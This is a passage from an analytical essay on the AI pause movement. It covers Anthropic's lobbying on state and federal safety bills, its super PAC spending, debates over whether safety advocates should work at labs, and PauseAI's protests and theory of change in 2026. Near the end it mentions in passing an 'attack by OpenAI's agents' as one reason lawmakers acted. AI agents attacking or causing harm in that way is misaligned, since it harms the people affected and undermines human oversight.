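The company's record on Wiener's next bill, SB 53, is better. Anthropic (2025) formally endorsed it in September 2025, and California passed it. Large developers must now publish a safety framework, report on the risks of new models, and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had asked for a year earlier. Elmore's complaint that the company generally withholds formal support does not fit this case. However, Anthropic said the bill would formalise what it and many other labs already did.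 The law also lets developers largely decide what their frameworks contain, so it did not prevent Anthropic from rewriting its responsible scaling policy five months later.

Anthropic's record is worse on New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill. Its co-founder Jack Clark publicly warned that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations, and that this was a real risk to smaller companies. Samin calls this a lie, because the bill covered only developers that spent over $100 million on computation. That threshold makes Clark's claim about smaller companies very hard to defend, though it does not show that he knew it was wrong.

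The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic has since broken with other big technology companies over a stricter proposal in Massachusetts. The bill would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks.

### Washington and the midterms

Congress could override all these state laws through federal pre-emption, by passing a national law that blocks states from making their own. In 2025 Amodei published an article opposing a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. Elmore says that Amodei never backed his opposition with real action. Samin alleges that in December 2024 Clark privately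 urged Congressman Jay Obernolte to support pre-emption. Samin cites no public document for this, and the company's later public position was different.

The best evidence of what Anthropic asks for in private came in October 2026, when somebody leaked a federal bill it had drafted. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had shown the draft to a few congressional offices, that it did not contain everything the company wanted, and that Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that circulating a bill shows what a company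 would settle for.

The leak partly supports Elmore. Anthropic was asking Congress for less than Amodei sought in public. In 2024 it had also told Newsom that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, and two years had now passed. But a company that wanted no regulation would hardly have drafted a bill to regulate itself. The reaction also shows the limits of moral cover, since Anthropic's reputation for safety did not protect it. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, found the company on the defensive within days.

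Anthropic's political spending is hard to reconcile with the claim that it lobbies like everyone else. By September 2026 it had given $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). By contrast, Leading the Future set out to discourage regulation, starting with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others.

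In a New York congressional primary, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, while groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting him. Bores lost, though the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Public First also donated to a group backing Wiener's run for Congress.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money crypto and AI super PACs spent in competitive races went to losing candidates. Money on this scale evidently could not buy the result, so Anthropic's donations should not get much credit for the shift towards regulation. Supporting regulation is also different from supporting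 a pause. The original SB 1047 came closer than any other state bill Anthropic has dealt with to letting a government stop a dangerous project in advance, and Anthropic asked legislators to weaken that part.

### Should people who fear AI work at a lab?

Many of the people the advocates want to recruit come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's staff and money. Elmore organised in the movement for a decade but no longer considers herself a member. She believes that its core now wants to be part of building AI, and that its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, refused to explore a pause in 2023 in order to serve Anthropic's interests. She offers no document to support that accusation. Some members replied that the disagreement was really about how well a pause campaign would work and how much safety research can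 be done inside a lab. Others said her tone was driving away people who already agreed with her.

In April 2025 Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, told everyone at a frontier lab to quit. She thought that joining had made sense when the labs were small and a few employees could shape their culture. Now, she argued, one idealist in a company of a thousand will not change it, and "the influence goes entirely the other way". A commenter called calebp answered with a list of possible benefits:

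- steering a lab at the most critical time;
- doing well-funded safety research;
- being in a position to warn governments;
- learning from the best people in the field;
- giving part of the salary to effective charities;
- changing colleagues' minds;
- influencing how a lab releases its systems and what people use them for.

He did not claim that these outweighed the costs, only that people should consider the option carefully.

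Joe Rogero took up several of the same points in a June 2025 essay for software engineers who had asked whether to join a lab, to which his answer is always no. He doubts that joining would put them in a good position to warn governments, because he expects labs to keep the most important information to senior staff, and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance and may wait too long for unmistakable evidence. He also rejects joining in order to learn, arguing that anyone good enough for a lab to hire as a researcher can already do good work elsewhere. Rogero credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark safety research, but expects them to use whatever they learn to build stronger models. His example is training models on human ratings of their answers, a technique for controlling AI that also made chatbots marketable. On this account, a researcher can contribute to safetywashing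 without meaning to.

Elmore's claim about influence is too strong. Samin, a critic of Anthropic, says the company softened its opposition to SB 1047 because its staff pushed back. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI employees. In both cases employees changed their company's politics, but neither case shows that staff can slow the training of new models.

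Elmore also argues that people who work at a lab, hope to work at one or have friends there are less likely to speak out, whether because of confidentiality agreements, ambition or loyalty. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied in the same discussion that people seeking jobs in AI policy face stronger pressure to stay silent, and that lab experience provides expertise and a better platform. He thought the argument shows at most that some people should keep their distance from the labs. When another commenter asked what would happen if effective altruists left the labs in large numbers, Elmore said that almost nothing would change there, but that the movement would become clearer and less impotent.

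If she is right about that, even a small gain for campaigning would justify people leaving the labs. PauseAI US had three staff and a projected annual budget of $440,000, so a few dozen capable recruits would transform it. But the gain depends on how many of those who quit would campaign, which nobody has measured. The labs also haven't hired all their potential critics. In a comment on *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, an Anthropic employee observes that much of the strongest opposition to the company also comes from effective altruism.

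### Carlsmith and "Sellout"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document on how Claude should behave. Much of his *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* could have come from a pause advocate. He thinks the technology that Anthropic and its rivals are building has a "double-digit" percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser world would forbid these companies from trying to build it.

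He joined anyway because he thought it might be the best way he could help. He expects Claude's instructions to matter more as models become more capable, and thinks he is well suited to the work. He also believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, through its research, its example to the industry and its ability to share evidence of danger, though he is less sure of this than he would like. Even if the company were harmful overall, he thinks one person's work there could still be good. A global halt would allow more time for safety research, so he wants somebody to be doing that research, and he does not want to rely entirely on a very long halt. He does not think Anthropic should shut down alone now, since some of its competitors would continue. He thinks it may need to drop out of the race at some point, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

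In *The moral critic of the AI industry*, Rorvig recounts that Elmore replied "Sellout" on X and called the post "grade A cope". Rorvig had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith and wondered afterwards whether that was too forgiving. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira credits Elmore with raising uncomfortable truths but objects to her psychoanalysing people, and asks whether public shaming will drive allies away from the movement for little benefit.

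Carlsmith and Elmore agree about the danger and about what a sane world would do. Elmore thinks that building superintelligence without scientific consensus and public consent is wrong in itself, so a good motive or a useful job does not excuse taking part. Carlsmith thinks someone can be right to work for a harmful institution if their own work does enough good. They also differ on the facts. Elmore thinks that countries can coordinate a halt and that researchers will not solve alignment in time, whereas Carlsmith wants people to work on both coordinating a halt and solving alignment.

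For Elmore, the most important comparison is between Carlsmith working at Anthropic and Carlsmith campaigning for a treaty. Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he declines to explain his thinking. He prefers the present world to one without Anthropic, but warns that this comparison may mislead because one also has to imagine what all its staff would be doing instead, a concern close to Elmore's objection.

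Carlsmith also takes seriously the risk that the job will change his judgement. He negotiated the freedom to publish on anything except his work there without the company's approval, and he plans to live so that he can afford to leave or lose the value of his shares. When a commenter asked why he would take shares at all, an Anthropic employee replied that owning them had little effect on decisions, and that a person's social and professional surroundings distort judgement far more. Another commenter objected that people do not notice everything that influences them. The employee was playing down the influence of money, but the advocates also argue that friends and colleagues distort judgement, and Carlsmith can do less about them than about his shares.

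## Can public pressure and law do what a safer lab cannot?

Elmore's advice to leave the labs and campaign is good only if campaigning can work. In a 2023 online debate among effective altruists about pausing AI, she explained why she thought it could. Da Rui and Fournes filled in more of the argument in their 2026 fundraising appeal.

### From private agreement to a treaty

In 2023 most people working on AI safety either did research, often at a lab, or advised officials in private. Elmore called this the inside game. She wanted more people to play the outside game, which meant putting pressure on the system from outside through protests, open letters and other means. Her model was animal welfare, where food companies agree to treat animals better partly because they would otherwise face a public campaign or activists filming inside their farms. AI companies faced nothing comparable, so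 they had little reason to agree to anyone's requests.

Elmore also thought public support would help governments slow the industry down. US federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental assessment of a large project. She thought a few extra years would be a godsend if dangerous AI might be only five years away, though people usually complain about such delays. Above all, she wanted companies to have to prove their systems safe, instead of critics having to prove them dangerous.

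Her historical examples include votes for women, laws against drunk driving and the prohibition of alcohol in the United States. She concedes that it is hard to prove what caused any of these changes, and a list of famous victories leaves out the movements that failed. Prohibition is also an awkward precedent for a pause that may have to last decades, because it was repealed after 13 years.

PauseAI's account begins with a hypothetical member of the European Parliament who finds an expert's briefing convincing but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting a growing industry and none of her voters have mentioned the subject. Something similar happened at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support.

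PauseAI wants the next politician to have heard from voters for months before the expert arrives. The letters don't need to be eloquent, because their number and persistence show that the writers may remember the issue at an election. Fournes, who used to work in finance, adds that speaking up becomes safer as more people do it, much as a fund manager who loses money keeps his clients if everyone else lost money too, but is ruined if he lost it alone. Staying out also becomes harder as more governments adopt rules. Then a shocking event angers the public and makes a treaty possible for a short time, provided that a movement already exists to use the opportunity.

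Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for a pause:

1. a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain politically by signing a treaty;
2. agreement among experts and other elites that pausing is the responsible course;
3. enough political will in several major powers that refusing to cooperate is unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
5. the ability to turn a sudden event into political action.

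They say PauseAI can help supply the first, third and fifth, and they leave the others mostly to scientists and policy organisations. The claim about the third is the most doubtful, because PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia when they wrote.

### The protests

PauseAI organised the first two protests below and co-organised the third. The later ones belong to a broader movement that grew quickly during 2026.

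| Date | Target | Organiser | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | PauseAI and a group called No AGI | A few dozen | Stop building human-level AI and working with the military |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | Dozens | Keep a promise to publish safety information |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, London | PauseAI and groups concerned with present-day harms | About 300 | A pause |
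| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | Marchers carried "Stop the AI Race" and "Pause AI" banners | Hundreds | An end to the race |
| 20 October 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Irreplaceable | About two dozen | A freeze while Congress writes rules |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | The Ban RSI campaign | About 100 | A ban on recursive self-improvement |
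| From 23 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Elliot Callender | One hunger striker, then a few more | An end to recursive self-improvement, among other conditions |

The 2025 protest had the clearest follow-up. PauseAI's British chapter wrote an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 60 policymakers signed it. The campaign accused Google of releasing a model before publishing the safety information it had promised. Politicians can ask a company to keep its word without supporting a pause, which probably helps explain why so many signed.

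PauseAI called the London march of February 2026 the largest AI safety protest up to that point. It reports that people who came because of present-day harms left in favour of a pause, though this is the organisers' own impression. The July march may have been as big, since Hunter (2026) also counted hundreds of people in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*.

The October protest was small in San Francisco but was part of a walkout in 50 American cities. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions had founded the walkout's organiser, Irreplaceable, two months earlier, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Some signs were about data centres' water use. Coalitions like this give PauseAI a difficult choice. It avoids general anti-AI campaigning so that the public won't see it as hostile to technology, but its theory of change depends on having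 many supporters, and many people who are angry about AI are angry for reasons other than extinction risk. One of its 2026 campaigns starts with the threat to jobs and then moves on to human extinction.

Ban RSI timed its rally for the day Anthropic went public. Its *Their IPO. Our lives* quotes Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company tells investors that each Claude model "assists in building the next" and that advanced AI might pose existential risks. Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, gave as a reason for targeting Anthropic that OpenAI would probably be less committed to recursive self-improvement if Anthropic were less committed to it. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September, joined the crowd.

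Police arrested four people for blocking the doors, including Stop AI's co-founder Guido Reichstadter. An officer said each would get a ticket and a court date (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Police in New York arrested at least four people that day at a separate protest outside the Nasdaq stock exchange (Wilkins, 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*). Climate, socialist and community groups joined the New York protest, and Hendrix (2026), in *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*, does not list PauseAI among them. Some of their signs read "Freeze AI", but a main complaint was that workers' pension funds would suffer if AI shares collapsed.

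One supporter, Tadepalli (2026), thought the San Francisco rally was too gentle. In *The pro-Anthropic protest*, Tadepalli praised the turnout but noticed inside jokes on the signs and a sign that read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier", as if Anthropic were an ally who had let the protesters down. A speaker shouted "shut it down!", then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli worried that reporters would see a family squabble. The protesters had turned out to oppose Anthropic, but they were giving it the kind of moral cover Elmore complains about.

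Callender, who is 22, began a hunger strike four days after the rally. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that meeting any one of eight conditions would end the strike. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) reports that Callender wants Anthropic to stop training AI, spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and put a warning on its products headed "AI might kill everyone". Anthropic did not immediately comment. The strike reached its tenth day on 2 December.

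No lab has stopped training because of a protest. The nearest thing to a concession was Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in AI research, announced 11 days after the rally. Ban RSI had demanded that companies keep the next generation of AI out of such research altogether. The rally may have added some pressure, but Anthropic was moving that way beforehand, and the prospectus Ban RSI quoted already mentioned possible changes to the company's safety policy.

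### What can campaigners take credit for?

PauseAI has done a lot with little money. It spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, while Anthropic gave more than sixty times as much to a single super PAC. In the first half of 2026, supporters in 14 countries sent thousands of emails to their representatives as part of a PauseAI campaign. Its German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the national parliament. About 200 people a month apply to volunteer.

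Eight MEPs attended PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, where Stuart Russell gave the main speech. PauseAI says the event led Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who steered the EU's AI Act through Parliament, to suggest extending the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The extended code would move towards restricting development once models passed certain capability thresholds. This resembles a conditional pause and is an impressive result for a group of this size, though it is still only a suggestion.

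PauseAI was due to run out of money in October 2026. It said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned, including in Asia. It is unclear whether it has raised either sum. The group's theory depends on its being ready when a crisis comes, so a gap in funding would do more damage to PauseAI than to a think tank that can publish its report a few months late.

Polls suggest that the advocates have many potential supporters. YouGov surveyed American adults in the week after the 2023 letter and found that 58% to 61% supported a pause on AI research, depending on how it framed the question. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51%. In August 2023, 58% supported a six-month pause, and 82% agreed that the country should go "slowly and deliberately" with AI, though that wording is easy to agree with. In November 2025, an Edelman poll found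 that only 32% of Americans trust AI.

People who support a six-month pause may not support PauseAI's treaty, which might last for decades. These polls also don't show how many people would change their vote over AI, and PauseAI's theory depends on that.

Congress now has proposals that would have seemed far-fetched when the movement began. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, describes three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The three are:

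- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act;
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would also make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model;
- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, which would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what pause advocates want, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three has become law, and none would stop frontier training outright.

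It is hard to say how much of this is due to protest. Elmore predicted in 2023 that calls for a pause would make milder regulation look moderate, and the three proposals fit. But lawmakers had other reasons to act in 2026, including the appeal from AI employees, the lab leaders' calls for a slowdown and the attack by OpenAI's agents. Those events would probably have led to bills even without protests. The evidence for PauseAI's theory would be stronger if a sponsor of one of the bills said that letters from voters had made the difference.

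### China and the pile-up of computing power

Critics of a pause often say that China would keep developing AI. Da Rui and Fournes, whose proposed treaty would also bind China, reply that talk of a race is partly self-fulfilling, because each side cites the other's haste to justify its own. They point out that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about existential risk, and that in 2025 China added loss of control to the dangers in its AI safety framework. They also acknowledge that Beijing was reportedly planning to spend $295 billion on data centres.

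The reply shows that a deal with China is possible, but public pressure is unlikely to persuade China to agree to one. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, and 87% of respondents there told Edelman they trust AI. Its government would have to want a treaty for its own reasons, such as fear of losing control or of falling behind an American lab. Western campaigners can make their own governments more willing to offer one.

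Another objection to a pause is that if training stops while chips and methods keep improving, the first company to resume could make a sudden leap. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 each year, and that hardware became 1.32 times cheaper. At those rates, training becomes 3.3 times cheaper each year, so after a three-year pause the same budget would go about 36 times as far (3.3 × 3.3 × 3.3).

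Elmore treats this as the one major way a pause could do harm, and admits that it could conceivably make a pause too dangerous. She suggests that regulators limit chip production or raise the permitted amount of computation in small scheduled steps, so that nobody scales up all at once. A pause should also slow improvements in methods, because researchers could no longer try new ideas on the largest models. These answers are reasonable, but they make the way governments end a pause almost as important as the decision to start it.

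### Would labs perform for the public?

A critic in the 2023 debate, who favoured a conditional pause, thought public campaigning would damage labs' existing safety research. The best of this work is technical and hard to explain. If labs had to please the public, the critic argued, they would put money into whatever looked good, and might eventually replace their safety teams with compliance and public relations staff. The critic thought politicians would face the same temptation, and compared the likely results to bans on plastic straws.

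This is a serious objection to vague demands such as "make AI safe". It has less force against a legal halt, because inspectors can check whether a data centre is training a large model. But until such a law exists, labs will choose how to respond to public pressure, and they will be tempted to make easy, visible gestures. Elmore answers that labs do little for outsiders without pressure. In 2023 independent testers depended on the labs' goodwill for access to their models, and she thought that enough public anger would make companies beg for an evaluation.

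Elmore worries more about party politics. If Donald Trump said he wanted to pause AI, she wrote, his opponents might support faster development just to disagree with him. She thinks AI will become a partisan issue whether or not advocates campaign, and that a broad coalition is the best protection. The SAFE AI Act has a single Republican backer, which suggests that cooperation between the parties is possible but still limited.

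### Could a pause last too long?

Elmore wants a pause to last until it is safe to proceed, which could be never. Some opponents fear that humanity would lose the benefits of AI for good, or that a permanent ban would require a global police state. The second fear comes from the falling cost of training. If a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today and training kept getting 3.3 times cheaper every year, the same model would cost about $6,500 in ten years, and governments would have to watch almost everyone to enforce the ban.

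The critic who preferred a conditional pause did not find this convincing. Governments could also ban research into better chips and training methods, and monitor large research groups and publications to enforce the ban, so that training never became so cheap. That would require less spying on individuals but much more control over science. The advocates' case for accepting such drawbacks is strongest if the danger is near. If it is decades away, a long ban gives up a great deal well before the protection is needed.

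Waiting for clearer evidence is risky because, as Elmore points out, nobody knows at what point AI development becomes dangerous. Winning a pause also takes years, so campaigners cannot time one precisely. She would rather stop early enough that a single violation of the pause could not produce superintelligence.

### The risk of violence

Some people who believe AI might kill everyone will conclude that violence against its developers is justified. After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, which PauseAI condemned, commentators asked whether the movement encourages such violence. Da Rui and Fournes list an association with violence among the ways their movement could fail, and say the damage would be "catastrophic" if PauseAI did not respond quickly. They promise to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence. Elmore wrote in 2023 that hostility towards AI companies might one day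 be useful, but that advocates must never use violence.

The advocates also have a practical reason to reject violence. Their plan depends on voters and politicians seeing them as reasonable, and research by Simpson and colleagues in 2018 suggests that violence makes protesters look unreasonable and reduces their support. Nor would an attack on one executive stop that lab, let alone its competitors, from training its next model. Still, some frightened people who join a public chat server may disagree, and a larger movement will attract more frightened people.

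Other critics find the movement too cautious. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent the danger is, according to AI safety advocates, and how open those advocates are to drastic measures. But their caution does not show that they are insincere, because someone who thinks only a treaty can remove the danger has good reason to avoid anything that would make politicians less willing to sign one.
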